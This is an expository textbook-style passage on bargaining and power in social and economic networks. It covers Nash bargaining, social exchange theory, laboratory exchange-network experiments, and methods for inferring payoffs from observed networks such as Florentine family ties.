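Manea's example of four sellers and nine buyers shows that counting contacts isn't enough to predict payoffs. One buyer has ties with all four sellers, and each seller also has two buyers with no ties to other sellers. The nine buyers share four sellers, a ratio of 4/9, and no smaller group of buyers has a lower ratio, so every buyer gets 4/13, or about 0.31. The buyer with four contacts does no better than those with one, because each seller always has someone else to sell to.

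The three approaches give these shares for very patient people:

| Network | Balanced outcome | Alternating public offers | Permanent market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Line of three | Middle 1, ends 0 | Middle 1, ends 0 | Middle 2/3, ends 1/3 |
| Line of four | Inner 2/3, ends 1/3 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Triangle | None | Not a buyer–seller network | 1/2 each |

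The line of three differs in the last column because the end players in Manea's model can wait. If one of them makes a deal today, a new player takes the middle position tomorrow, and the other can still bargain. This is also why the model makes a prediction for the triangle.

The line of four shows a deeper disagreement about whether an alternative should affect the split when nobody would take it. In the balanced outcome, Ola gets 2/3 from Pia partly because she could get 1/3 from Rik. But if Pia offered only 1/2, Ola would lose by leaving for 1/3. A strategic Pia would therefore ignore the threat, and both strategic models give Ola 1/2. Nash's rule still gives her a larger share because of the alternative. This is more reasonable if talks sometimes collapse by accident, because people then do end up with their alternatives. The next section covers laboratory experiments on exchange networks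 that have tested such cases.

Who leaves the market also affects efficiency. In a model by Abreu and Manea, pairs who reach agreement leave and nobody replaces them. Bayati and colleagues report that on some networks, every equilibrium of this model is inefficient if people's strategies depend only on who is still present. People who can base their behaviour on past events can avoid most of the loss if they are patient enough.

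Manea also asks which networks would last if ties cost nothing. In that case cutting a tie never helps anyone, but a network is pairwise stable only if everyone gets 1/2. In the line of three, the two people at the ends would form a tie, raising each of their payoffs from 1/3 to 1/2. People add ties to escape a weak bargaining position, as they did when $c$ was 0.3 in Jackson and Wolinsky's example. If ties had a cost, some of it would be wasted.

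### Agreeing on what to say

People can bargain over opinions as well as money. Dee and Eli, who privately hold 0 and 1, state 1/3 and 2/3 when each chooses alone, at a cost of 2/9 each. These costs are their outside options when they bargain. Their positions are symmetric, so the Nash bargaining solution has them state 2/5 and 3/5, which lowers each person's cost to 1/5. This is also the planner's solution.

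Dee and Eli each have a reason to break the agreement. If Eli says 3/5 as promised, Dee's best response is 3/10, which lowers her cost from 0.2 to 0.18 and raises his to 0.25. Eli can gain in the same way, and if both keep responding to each other, they return to the equilibrium of 1/3 and 2/3. The equilibrium needs no enforcement because neither gains by leaving it alone. The agreement does need something to enforce it, such as a signed statement or the prospect of many more conversations in which a broken promise would count against them.

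Without transfers, Fay, Gus and Hal can't improve on their equilibrium, even if they can make binding promises. If Gus states $m$, Fay's cost is at least $m^2/2$ and Hal's is at least $(1-m)^2/2$, whatever opinions they state. In equilibrium both have a cost of 1/8, so Fay would refuse any agreement with $m$ above 1/2, and Hal would refuse any with $m$ below 1/2. When $m$ is 1/2, their equilibrium costs are the lowest they can get. An agreement on the planner's opinions would help only Gus.

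If Gus can pay Fay and Hal, the three can save 1/24 in total by moving to the planner's opinions. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gains 1/72. Gus pays the other two 1/36 each, and all three end up with a cost of 1/9. This assumes that a unit of money offsets the same amount of discomfort for each person. We can learn from the payments how much discomfort people would accept for money, which we can't learn from their statements, but this works only for people who would take money to change what they say.

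### When everyone must accept one position

Many negotiations have to end in a single position, such as a tax rate or a joint statement. Suppose Dee and Eli must settle on one number $x$, each loses the squared distance from $x$ to their private view, and each loses $D$ if they fail to agree. Dee has a bargaining weight of 2/3 and Eli 1/3. The Nash bargaining solution maximises

$$(D - x^2)^{2/3}\,\big(D - (1-x)^2\big)^{1/3}.$$

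Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

$$2x\,\big(D - (1-x)^2\big) = (1-x)\,(D - x^2).$$

| Cost of failure, $D$ | Agreed position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 0.368 |
| 10 | 0.341 |
| Without limit | 0.333 |

The last figure is the mean of the two private views, weighted by bargaining power. When $D$ is large, $\log(D - \text{loss})$ is close to $\log D - \text{loss}/D$, so maximising the weighted sum of logarithms amounts to minimising the weighted sum of squared distances. The weighted mean minimises this sum for any number of people. When the loss from failing to agree is smaller, the result moves towards Eli. At a position of 1/3 he is close to preferring no deal, so a small move towards him raises his gain by a larger proportion than it lowers Dee's.

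Political scientists had used this weighted mean before anyone connected it to Nash. In 1991 Van den Bos predicted decisions of the European Community by averaging the governments' initial positions, weighting each by the government's capabilities times the issue's salience, meaning how much the government cared about it. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2004), in *Bargaining in the European Union and Shifts in Actors' Policy Positions*, report that Christopher Achen later showed that this mean approximates the Nash bargaining solution for any number of parties, provided that they all regard failure as far worse than any agreement. This condition is plausible for governments that must go on working together for years. Achen (2006), in *Institutional realism and bargaining models*, describes political decisions as having two stages, free-form bargaining followed by a formal vote. Votes also matter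 during the bargaining, because parties with more votes have a stronger position.

The mean also depends on the losses being squared. If Dee and Eli instead lose the absolute distance, the agreed position is $(2-D)/3$ for $D$ between 1 and 2. For any larger $D$ it is 0, which is exactly what Dee, who has the greater weight, wants. The agreed position is then a weighted median instead of an average, as in the opinion models where people measured disagreement by absolute distance. Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, criticises an influential model of international negotiation on similar grounds, arguing that one should expect some compromise that Nash's solution doesn't allow when paired with linear losses.

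In *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, Schneider, Finke and Bailer tested several versions of the Nash bargaining solution on 66 legislative decisions. The version that took salience into account predicted outcomes best. Versions that gave more weight to governments with more resources were less accurate on average, and constraints from national parliaments mattered little. The results therefore support one factor in Van den Bos's weights, how much a government cares, better than the other, how strong it is. Nash's solution is limited as a model of majority voting because it never leaves anyone worse off than having no deal, whereas an outvoted government can be.

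Arregui and colleagues studied the governments' positions as well as the outcomes. For 72 disputed issues in 28 proposals, they compared each party's initial position with its position just before the decision. The parties often changed position, and models of compromise and exchange fitted these changes better than a model in which parties challenge one another and can break agreements.

Two actors can both gain by exchanging positions across issues. Suppose two equally powerful ministers disagree on two issues, with one wanting 0 on both and the other wanting 100. The one who wants 0 gives the first issue a salience of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and the other has the reverse. The salience-weighted mean positions are 20 and 80, and each minister's salience-weighted loss is $0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 80 = 32$. If each adopts the other's position on the issue they care less about, the outcomes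 become 0 and 100, and each loses only 20. A third minister who was content with 20 and 80 would be worse off. In the exchange model, such deals bind within a round of bargaining but not from one round to the next.

Negotiators may also disagree about each other's preferences, and then nobody can calculate a weighted mean that both will trust. They can instead follow a procedure designed to lead them to a compromise. In *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026), two people take turns proposing sets of possible policies from which the other must choose. If both think ahead correctly, the procedure always ends in the efficient compromise that the paper defines.

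Bargaining and repeated averaging under DeGroot's rule can both produce a weighted mean, so finding one in the data doesn't prove that anyone bargained. Averaging led the three colleagues to 2 office days because two people listened to Ben. If they negotiated with equal power, and failing to agree would be very bad for all of them, they would settle on 1.67. With the right weights, either model could produce either number.

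Changing the penalty for failure would help to distinguish bargaining from averaging. A bargained position should move as the penalty shrinks, by about 0.03 when $D$ falls from 10 to 2 in Dee and Eli's case, while averaging has no such term. People may also differ in what they say afterwards. Colleagues who have persuaded one another that two days is right will give that number to anyone who asks, whereas a minister who has only agreed to a position will state it while the agreement holds and may go back to the old one when the next proposal reopens the question.

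## How payoff models relate to social exchange theory

Although Gus could pay Fay and Hal to change what they said, neighbours rarely use money this way. They reward one another with thanks, approval, favours and deference. Social exchange theory, which sociologists and social psychologists developed from the late 1950s, treats ordinary dealings between people as exchanges of such rewards. Its founders used little mathematics, but many of their ideas correspond to terms in a payoff function.

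### Approval in return for agreement

In *Social Behavior as Exchange*, the sociologist George Homans (1958) started from experiments on pigeons. A pigeon that gets corn for pecking a target pecks it again, more often when hungry than when full, and eventually gives up if the corn stops. Homans suggested that people respond to one another's behaviour in the same way. If the members of a group approve of those who agree with them, someone who values their approval will tend to agree, but less readily once she has had plenty of it.

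In the quadratic cost for opinions, the penalty for disagreeing with a neighbour can represent the loss of that neighbour's approval, and the influence weight measures how much the approval is worth. The other term is the cost of leaving one's intrinsic opinion. Homans needed a similar cost to explain an experiment by the psychologist Harold Gerard.

Gerard formed groups to discuss an industrial dispute and predict how it would end. He told some groups that their members would like one another very much, and others that they would not find one another particularly likable. Later he asked each member alone for an opinion and counted those who had moved towards the rest of their group. A paid participant also argued with each member, always against the group's majority view, and Gerard counted those who moved towards the paid participant's position.

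| Group | Member's first opinion | Moved towards the group | Moved towards the paid participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likable | Agreed with the group | 0% | 7% |
| Likable | Mildly disagreed | 12% | 13% |
| Likable | Strongly disagreed | 44% | 25% |
| Not likable | Agreed with the group | 0% | 20% |
| Not likable | Mildly disagreed | 15% | 38% |
| Not likable | Strongly disagreed | 9% | 8% |

Homans argued that members wanted both acceptance by the group and the "maintenance of one's personal integrity", which they got by sticking to their own opinion. Strong dissenters often couldn't have both. Many gave way in likable groups, where they would lose a lot of acceptance by holding out, but few moved in the other groups, where they had little to lose.

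The quadratic cost predicts part of this pattern. If a member gives the group a total weight of $w$, her best response is to move a share $w/(1+w)$ of the way towards it, so strong dissenters should move further in likable groups. But the formula also predicts that strong dissenters move further than mild ones in every group, whereas in the less likable groups they moved less often. Gerard counted how many people moved, not how far, so this isn't a direct test. The result does fit a cost in which distant opinions pull less strongly. Homans claimed only "a little support" from the experiment, and he chose his explanation after seeing the results.

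Homans also described something close to a best response. A member can put less effort into pleasing the group at the cost of some approval, and he settles where no such change would leave him better off. Homans doubted, though, that people reason "like one of the theoretical antagonists in the Theory of Games". He expected people to change their behaviour most when their profit, the reward minus the value of the alternative they gave up, is lowest. Someone who optimises perfectly would never change while that profit was positive. For Homans, a small profit only makes change more likely, which is closer to models in which random shocks affect people's choices.

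### Prestige in return for advice

Homans's main example of a network that grows out of exchange came from Peter Blau, who had studied sixteen agents in a US federal law-enforcement agency. The agents investigated firms and often had doubts about the regulations. Taking these doubts to the supervisor might hurt their ratings, so they asked one another, although the rules nominally forbade it. The agent who asked got help and in return admitted that the other was more competent, while the agent who answered gained prestige but lost working time.

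Each further request took more of the asker's self-confidence, and each further interruption took more of an expert's time and brought less additional prestige. Suppose an expert's advice is worth 6, but the $n$th request in a month lowers the asker's payoff by $n$ through lost pride. Help from an equal is worth 4, and returning the favour takes away 1.5, which leaves 2.5. The first three requests to the expert have net payoffs of 5, 4 and 3, but a fourth would bring only 2, so the agent takes the fourth question to an equal. As in this example, Blau observed that many agents consulted a few experts now and then, while the less competent agents also formed pairs and trios that traded help on nearly equal terms. Colleagues didn't much like the one or two experts who refused to help.

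In a 1964 book, Blau based a general account of power on exchanges like these. Someone who regularly needs a benefit may be unable to reciprocate, get it elsewhere, take it by force or do without it. They must then repay the giver by complying with the giver's wishes, which gives the giver power. In a payoff model, this compliance would be a transfer. But in the bargaining models, people agree on a transfer when they make the deal, while the debts Blau described are open-ended, and the giver can decide later what to ask for.

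### Alternatives and dependence

In *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959), the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley proposed that people judge a relationship against two standards. The *comparison level* is what a person feels she ought to get, given her past experience and what she sees others getting, and it determines whether she is satisfied. The *comparison level for alternatives* is the least she would accept before leaving for the best alternative, and it determines whether she stays. An employee can therefore be unhappy in her job for years but stay because her alternatives are worse. In a payoff model, the comparison level for alternatives is the outside option, but the models in earlier sections have nothing that corresponds to the comparison level.

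Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, turned alternatives into a theory of power. He objected to asking who is powerful, because a person may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another. For him, power belongs to a relation, and the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}.$$

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A can provide and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Emerson left the exact formula to be settled by evidence. In a payoff model, a natural candidate is the payoff B would lose if the tie broke.

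| Social exchange theory | Payoff model |
|---|---|
| Approval for agreeing | Penalty for disagreeing with neighbours |
| Personal integrity | Penalty for leaving one's intrinsic opinion |
| Deference, compliance or status | Transfer |
| Comparison level for alternatives | Outside option |
| Dependence | Loss from cutting the tie |

Emerson illustrated the theory with two children who have only each other to play with and take turns choosing the game. Then a third child moves in and gets to know one of them, who now needs the old friend less. The old friend starts saying yes more often, even if none of the three understands why.

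Emerson listed four changes that could restore the balance, and each would alter a different part of a payoff model. The neglected child can lose interest in playing, which would lower the tie's value to her. She can find other playmates, which would change the network. She can give the more popular child status so that he values her company more, which would raise the tie's value to him. Or she and the newcomer can act as a unit, which would leave him no alternative to them and change the set of players.

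Emerson concluded from the search for new playmates that "power networks tend to achieve closure", as when the neglected child and the newcomer become friends. In Jackson and Wolinsky's model, the two ends of the line of three also formed a tie, but only when the cost of a tie was low enough. Emerson's argument has no such condition.

### Equal dependence

Karen Cook and Toshio Yamagishi proposed in 1992 that exchange partners settle on terms that leave them equally dependent on each other. If $i$ earns $\gamma_i$ from a deal with $j$ and could get $a_i$ elsewhere, $i$ would lose $\gamma_i - a_i$ without the deal. Equal dependence therefore means

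$$\gamma_i - a_i = \gamma_j - a_j,$$

which is the condition for a balanced outcome. Cook and Yamagishi also required the outcome to be stable, so their rule and the balanced outcome always pick the same divisions. As Azar, Birnbaum and colleagues (2009), in *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks*, report, the economist Sharon Rochford had reached the idea independently. Bonacich (2011), in *The Power-Dependence Solution to Five Exchange Networks*, identifies it as an application of the kernel, an older concept from cooperative game theory, in which neither member of a pair has a better alternative to threaten the other with.

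Exchange researchers often make each deal worth 24 points. In the line of four, the balanced shares of 1/3 and 2/3 give Pia 8 points and Ola 16. Without their deal, Pia would lose all 8 of her points. Ola would also lose 8, because she could get the other 8 from Rik. At these shares the two depend equally on the deal, so Ola's stronger position shows in her larger share.

Rochford, as well as Cook and Yamagishi, described how a group could reach such a division by adjusting one pair at a time. Suppose Ola and Pia start by splitting 24 evenly, as do Rik and Sam. Ola could also get 12 from Rik, so she and Pia change their split to 18 and 6. Rik could now get only 6 from Ola, so he and Sam change theirs to 15 and 9. Further adjustments take Ola to 16.5, Rik to 15.75 and Ola to about 16.1, and both approach 16.

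The rule makes a surprising prediction about longer lines when everyone can make only one deal:

| People in the line | Earnings under equal dependence, from one end to the other |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 12 |
| 3 | 0, 24, 0 |
| 4 | 8, 16, 16, 8 |
| 5 | 0, 24, 0, 24, 0 |

In a line of three people, the middle person gets everything. If each end person gains another contact, making a line of five, the middle person gets nothing, because both of her contacts now have someone weaker to deal with. Lengthening the line reverses the advantage between her and her contacts, whereas Emerson expected lengthening a network to balance some of its relations.

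### Who got the better deals in the laboratory

Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi tested the line of five in *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* (1983). Measures of centrality favour the middle person, who is closest to everyone else and connects the two halves. The researchers predicted that the two people next to her would have more power, because two deals are still possible if she is removed but only one if either of them is. Participants bargained over points by computer, and these two eventually got the better terms, as predicted. Centrality is therefore a poor guide to bargaining power when one deal rules out another.

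In the line of four, an alternative raises a person's share even when nobody would take it up, though often by less than equal dependence predicts. If unused alternatives had no effect, as patient strategic bargainers would reason, Ola and Pia should split equally. David Easley and Jon Kleinberg report in their textbook *Networks, Crowds, and Markets* (2010) that people in Ola's position have earned between 7/12 and 2/3 of the deal, or 14 to 16 points of 24.

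Whitmeyer (1997), in *Applying General Equilibrium Analysis & Game Theory to Exchange Networks*, argues that stable outcomes, which game theorists call the core, suit most of these laboratory experiments better than a market equilibrium does. A market equilibrium assumes many people in every position, as if the network were one of many similar ones, but each laboratory network stands alone.

The early experiments used at most six people. In *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks*, Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues (2010) had 36 people bargain at once. They combined eight networks with various limits on how many deals each person could make, which gave 18 set-ups, and ran each three times with people in new positions. Every tie was worth $2, which was lost unless the two people it connected agreed within 60 seconds on how to split it. Each person saw their contacts' offers, how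 many ties those contacts had, how many deals they could make, and the best offers available to them.

Many of the directions that exchange theory predicts held up:

- When everyone could make one deal, a person's share rose with their number of contacts (a correlation of 0.59) and fell with the number of contacts their contacts had (−0.60).
- In a grid where half the people could make one deal and half could make three, those limited to one got 57 per cent of the deals between the two groups. They needed only one partner, while the others were looking for three.
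- The network mattered beyond what people could see. Six people each had six contacts, and all of those contacts had seven. For three of the six, the contacts were also tied to people who had nobody else to deal with, and these three got 35 per cent of their deals on average. The other three got 57 per cent.

The last result is hard to explain unless the effects of competition spread through the network. A contact whose partners have no one else to trade with doesn't need to offer much, and this affects a person even if she can't see those partners. An older theory by Barry Markovsky and colleagues predicts this alternation because it treats odd-length paths from a person as helping her and even-length paths as hurting her. In the line of five, subtracting the number of even-length paths from the number of odd-length paths gives 0, 2, 0, 2 and 0 for the five positions, the same ranking as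 equal dependence.

The sizes of the splits fitted the predictions less well. Of 1,271 deals, 423 were exactly equal, and the average split was about 60 to 40. In the games on irregular networks where everyone could make one deal, equal dependence predicts at least 30 deals in which one side takes 98 per cent or more, because people with no other contacts should underbid one another. There were only six, and only ten deals gave one side more than 90 per cent. In an earlier session without limits on the number of deals, 82 per cent of the splits were exactly equal, which is the split that Chakraborty and Kearns's model predicts for sums of a few dollars.

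People chose their partners well, but they also sometimes refused deals that would have benefited both sides. The groups earned 92.1 per cent of what was possible. More than half of the loss came from pairs who could both have made another deal but didn't, which happened in 36 of the 54 games. If all such pairs had agreed, the groups would have done better in every set-up than a computer program that paired people at random.

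Thibaut and Kelley's comparison level, the outcome a person feels entitled to, can explain why someone with no outside options would still refuse a small share. Suppose she feels entitled to half of the $2 and feels a loss of 50 cents for every dollar she falls short. A share of $x$ dollars is then worth $x - 0.5(1-x)$ to her, so she refuses anything below 33 cents, and the other side can take at most 83 per cent. A payoff function can include such a term, but the modeller needs evidence for its size.

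In the Pennsylvania group's session without deal limits, people closed between 72 and 85 per cent of possible deals when they knew that nobody had costs, and between 93 and 97 per cent when their partners might have had hidden costs but in fact had none. A low offer may be easier to accept if the other side might have a reason for it. But the games with possible hidden costs came in the second half of the session, so practice could account for some of the increase. Some even splits may have causes other than a sense of fairness. Sixty seconds may be too short for competition to drive offers down to nothing, and those who took longer to close their deals got larger shares on average.

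Norman Braun and Thomas Gautschi's model predicts milder splits by making bargaining weights depend on the network. Each person's weight rises with their own number of contacts and falls with the number their contacts have, and the two sides divide the deal in proportion to their weights. The model matches two of the Pennsylvania correlations. It can't explain the results for the six people whose immediate surroundings were identical, because nothing beyond a contact's number of ties has any effect, and it doesn't distinguish people by how many deals they can make.

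### Learning, reciprocity and commitment

The forces described so far are much the same in exchange theory and the payoff models, but the two differ more on how people respond to them. In Homans's theory, people repeat actions that were rewarded before. Suppose Pia visits a friend whose company used to be worth 10 to her and is now worth 0, while an evening with someone else is worth 3. After each visit, she moves her estimate halfway towards the value she just experienced. The estimate falls from 10 to 5 and then to 2.5, so she makes two visits before she changes her plans. In a payoff model that assumes she knows the values, she stops visiting at once.

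In the opinion models, the two predictions often agree once behaviour has settled, and the final state is often easier to calculate than the path to it, as advocates of payoff models can point out. But people can also stop learning before they find their best option. If Pia believes that a new acquaintance is worth 2 when he is really worth 6, she may keep seeing someone worth 3 and never find out. Her behaviour is stable, but it is a best response only to her mistaken belief.

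A second difference is that exchange theorists treat the duty to return a favour as a force of its own, while payoff modellers try to derive it. Suppose two colleagues do each other a favour every month that costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the receiver, so each gains 2 a month. Someone who accepts a favour without returning it gets 3 that month and nothing afterwards, if the other then stops. If each month counts $\beta$ times as much as the one before, continuing is worth $2/(1-\beta)$, so both keep helping when $\beta$ is at least 1/3. This explains why favours last among colleagues but not among strangers on a train. It doesn't explain why favours start, since never helping each other is also an equilibrium. A norm of reciprocity can determine which of the two happens. The form of exchange also seems to matter. *Power use in cooperative competition* reports that research in this tradition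 has shown that different forms of exchange produce different levels of trust and power.

Commitment is harder to put into the standard models. Emerson defined the cohesion of a relation as the average of the two sides' dependence, regardless of any difference between them. Two people with no alternatives who split 24 points equally each depend on the other for 12. Ola and Pia each depend on the other for 8. Neither pair has a power imbalance, but the first is more cohesive. For relationships between firms, Gulati and Sytch (2007) give two reasons why strong mutual dependence leads to more trust and joint action. Both sides have more to lose from a quarrel, which a payoff model can include, and over time they also come to value the relationship more for its own sake.

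That second process changes what people want. Emerson described a similar process, *cost reduction*, in which someone who repeatedly gives in to a more powerful partner may revise her values until giving in no longer hurts. A payoff function with fixed intrinsic opinions rules this out, but Bolletta and Pin's model allows a version of it because each stated opinion becomes the next period's private one. Exchange theorists describe this kind of change better. Payoff modellers object that a theory in which values can change to fit any behaviour predicts little unless it also specifies how fast and in which direction they change.

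Exchange theory and payoff models also tend to treat the network differently. Homans, Blau and Emerson all described people finding and dropping partners, but most laboratory work fixes the network in advance so that researchers can see what each position is worth. These experiments have given the theory its clearest evidence, but they can't show which networks people would build, which is the question models of tie formation address.

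Two of the bargaining models combine parts of both approaches. In Bayati and colleagues' model, people follow a simple rule, as Homans might have expected, and still reach equal dependence, but their ties are fixed. Jackson and Wolinsky let people choose their ties, and their condition of equal bargaining power amounts to equal dependence for a whole network, but people compare only the networks immediately available to them. Neither model includes memory of past favours, so a partner of twenty years is worth no more than a stranger who offers the same terms.

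## Recovering payoffs from observed networks

The calculations so far have started from payoffs and derived a network. Some researchers work in the opposite direction, looking for payoffs under which an observed network would be stable. The researcher sets what each deal is worth in a bargaining experiment, but elsewhere researchers can often see which friendships or alliances exist without knowing what they are worth to the people in them.

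### What a line of four reveals about costs

Suppose a researcher finds the four freelancers tied in a line, Pia to Ola, Ola to Rik and Rik to Sam. She assumes that the connections model applies with $\delta = 0.5$ and wants to know $c$, the cost of a tie to each person in it. If the line is pairwise stable, each existing tie puts an upper limit on $c$, because both people must find it worth keeping, and each missing tie puts a lower limit.

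| Tie | Benefit to each end, before the cost | What follows for $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pia–Ola, present | Pia 0.875, Ola 0.5 | At most 0.5 |
| Ola–Rik, present | 0.75 each | At most 0.75 |
| Pia–Sam, missing | 0.375 each | At least 0.375 |
| Pia–Rik, missing | Pia 0.375, Rik 0.25 | More than 0.25 |

The other two pairs mirror Pia–Ola and Pia–Rik, so $c$ lies between 0.375 and 0.5. The line doesn't determine a single value, because every cost in this range leads to the same decisions. If the researcher doesn't know $\delta$ either, she learns only that $c$ lies between $\delta - \delta^3$ and $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.9$, that range is 0.171 to 0.9.

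Some networks are inconsistent with the model at any cost. If the freelancers form two separate pairs, each person keeps their one tie only if $c$ is at most $\delta$. But a tie between the pairs would bring each person it joins $\delta + \delta^2$, so its absence requires $c$ to be at least that much. No cost meets both conditions, whatever $\delta$ is. Giving every pair its own cost would let the model fit this network, but it would also let the model fit any other, so the inequalities are informative only if the researcher limits how much payoffs can differ between people.

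A second difficulty is that one payoff function can have several stable networks. At $c = 0.4$, both the line and the star are stable. The inequalities for the line still hold, but they don't give the probability of the line, which the researcher needs for most statistical methods. To get that probability, she has to add a model of how networks form, such as Watts's process of random meetings, under which the line appears with probability 11/15. If she could observe many separate groups of four with the same payoffs, she could check the model against the shares of lines and stars, but with one group she has to assume it.

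### The tastes of Florentine families

In a large network, some inequality usually fails for every plausible payoff, so the researcher needs a measure of how badly each candidate fails. Pagan and Dörfler (2019), in *Game theoretical inference of human behavior in social networks*, estimate such payoffs separately for each node. Ties run one way, and each node decides whom it follows but not who follows it. Its payoff is

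$$V_i = \alpha_i t_i + \beta_i u_i - \gamma_i c_i.$$

- Influence, $t_i$, counts the node's followers, then adds their followers at a discount $\delta_i$, and the next step out at $\delta_i^2$. It stops there because people rarely know more of the network.
- Shared contacts, $u_i$, counts, for each person the node follows, how many others it follows who also follow that person.
- The cost, $c_i$, is the number of ties the node maintains.

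A positive $\beta_i$ corresponds to the sociologist James Coleman's emphasis on the support people get from a circle whose members know one another, and a negative $\beta_i$ corresponds to the sociologist Ronald Burt's emphasis on the advantage of connecting people who don't otherwise know one another.

Besides Nash equilibrium, Pagan and Dörfler use what they call a pairwise-Nash equilibrium, in which no node gains by changing one outgoing tie, and no two nodes can revise the ties between them so that one gains and the other doesn't lose. Suppose four people all follow one another, with $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 3$. Each gets $6 - 9 = -3$. Dropping one tie would lower a person's payoff to $2 - 6 = -4$, so nobody does, and the network is a pairwise-Nash equilibrium. But dropping all three would raise it to 0, so the network isn't a Nash equilibrium.

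Even the sign of $\beta$ can't be inferred from the same complete network. With $\alpha = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the network is stable under both notions for any $\beta$ above $-0.625$. People who like shared contacts would keep all their ties, and so would people who mildly dislike shared contacts but value influence.

Pagan and Dörfler use the Nash condition to estimate the parameters. Only the ratios of the other parameters to $\gamma_i$, the cost of a tie, affect decisions, so each node has three unknowns: how much it values returned ties ($\theta_1$), ties that lead back to it through longer loops ($\theta_2$), and shared contacts ($\theta_3$), all relative to that cost. For each candidate set of values, they calculate how much the node would gain from each alternative choice of ties. They ignore the alternatives that would make it worse off, combine the squares of the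 remaining gains, and choose the values that minimize the result.

Suppose Pia follows Ola, who follows her back. Ola and Rik follow each other, and Rik doesn't follow Pia. Leaving longer loops aside, Pia's options are worth the following:

| Whom Pia follows | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Ola | $\theta_1 - 1$ |
| Rik | $-1$ |
| Both | $\theta_1 + 2\theta_3 - 2$ |

Following only Ola is a best response for Pia if $\theta_1$ is at least 1 and $\theta_3$ is at most 1/2. So Pia must value a returned tie at least as much as it costs her, but she may strongly dislike shared contacts or mildly enjoy them. If Ola didn't follow her back, no parameter values would explain Pia's choice. The method would then report the values that violate the best-response conditions least, with confidence intervals.

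Pagan and Dörfler applied this to the marriage and business ties of leading families in fifteenth-century Florence. In their data, a marriage tie runs from the bride's family to the groom's, and a business tie runs to the more prosperous family. The Medici's estimated taste for shared contacts was negative in each network, which fits a family that acted as an intermediary between others. When the two networks were combined, the estimate became positive. The sociologists John Padgett and Christopher Ansell had already described the pattern behind this change. The Medici didn't marry the families in their party with whom they did business, so families with no tie in one network could have a tie in the other.

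The change of sign is the most useful part of the result because it shows that a researcher who sees only one kind of tie can infer the opposite of a person's actual taste. The estimates are weaker evidence about what the Medici intended. The researchers chose the Medici as a well-studied case to check their method against, according to *Can social network structure reveal human behavior?*, an account of the project. Agreement with the historians is reassuring, but the historians' conclusions were known beforehand. The direction of the business ties also comes from relative wealth, whereas the model treats every outgoing tie as the family's own choice.

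With this method, it is easy to mistake people's circumstances for their preferences. In one application, eleven employees of an Australian bank branch named the colleagues they would confide in. The managers seemed to avoid shared contacts, while the tellers seemed to like them. Pagan and Dörfler themselves point out that there are few people at the top of a hierarchy, so a manager has little opportunity to form a close circle with equals, whatever her preferences.

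Pagan and Dörfler also applied the method to artificial networks in which newcomers pick contacts at random, with a higher chance of picking popular ones. Newcomers appeared to value returned ties and shared contacts while the network was small, and less so as it grew. Pagan and Dörfler present this as a strategic interpretation of random growth. Because these newcomers had no preferences, the result is also a reason to compare any estimate with the one the method gives for a network formed by chance.

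### Two types of node and four shapes

In *Strategic Origins of Network Structure*, Riedl and Smead (October 2026) estimate far fewer numbers. They sort nodes into two types, X and Y, that never change. An X gets $a$ from a tie to another X and $c$ from a tie to a Y. A Y gets $b$ from a tie to an X and $d$ from a tie to another Y. In choosing partners, an X therefore only has to compare $a$ with $c$, and a Y only has to compare $b$ with $d$. Two comparisons with two possible results each give four shapes:

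| | Y gets more from Y ($d > b$) | Y gets more from X ($b > d$) |
|---|---|---|
| **X gets more from X ($a > c$)** | Each type keeps to itself | Everybody turns to X, which becomes the core |
| **X gets more from Y ($c > a$)** | Everybody turns to Y, which becomes the core | Each type turns to the other |

The boundaries between the shapes are $a = c$ and $b = d$, however many nodes there are of each type. With three types, each type has three possible favourites, which gives $3^3 = 27$ shapes.

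In practice, nodes don't send every tie to their favourite type. If $x$ and $y$ are the fractions of nodes of each type, the share of an X's ties that go to other Xs is

$$\frac{x a^\ell}{x a^\ell + y c^\ell}.$$

Riedl and Smead's rationality parameter, $\ell$, is the number of rounds in which nodes, starting from random mixing, shift their ties in proportion to the payoff from each partner type. Suppose the types are equally common and $a$ is twice $c$. The share of ties that go to the type with payoff $a$ is then 1/2 when $\ell = 0$, 2/3 when $\ell = 1$, 8/9 when $\ell = 3$ and 0.999 when $\ell = 10$. But the share would also be 8/9 if $\ell$ were 1 and $a$ were eight times $c$. We can't tell from one network whether nodes choose carefully with mild preferences or carelessly with strong ones, so Riedl and Smead set $\ell$ to 3 and estimate the payoffs on that basis.

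To fit the payoffs, Riedl and Smead start from a stochastic block model, a standard model that sorts nodes into groups and gives every pair of groups its own probability of a tie. They replace these free probabilities with the ones their formula implies. A program alternates between sorting the nodes into types and adjusting the payoffs, repeats this from many starting points, and keeps the best result. They then compare the fit with that of the ordinary block model, with a penalty for each extra parameter.

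In a karate club of 34 members that had split into two factions, the payoff version recovered the factions and estimated that each preferred its own members. After a penalty for the number of parameters, it also scored better than the ordinary block model on networks of dolphins and political blogs. But the two versions fitted almost equally well before the penalty, so the advantage came from having one fewer parameter.

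A good fit is also nearly guaranteed when ties are mutual. Three numbers describe how two groups connect: the total number of ties and the share of them inside each group. The payoff version takes the total from the data, and its two free payoffs can produce almost any pair of shares. Pair-specific costs raise the same difficulty.

With one-way ties, data can contradict the model, because it implies that nodes of both types send the same number of ties on average. Riedl and Smead created an artificial network in which one group sent three times as many ties as the other, and the ordinary block model did far better on it. Their main real example of a one-way network, international trade, can't contradict the model in this way, because they kept only each country's 20 largest outgoing trade partners, so every country sends about the same number of ties.

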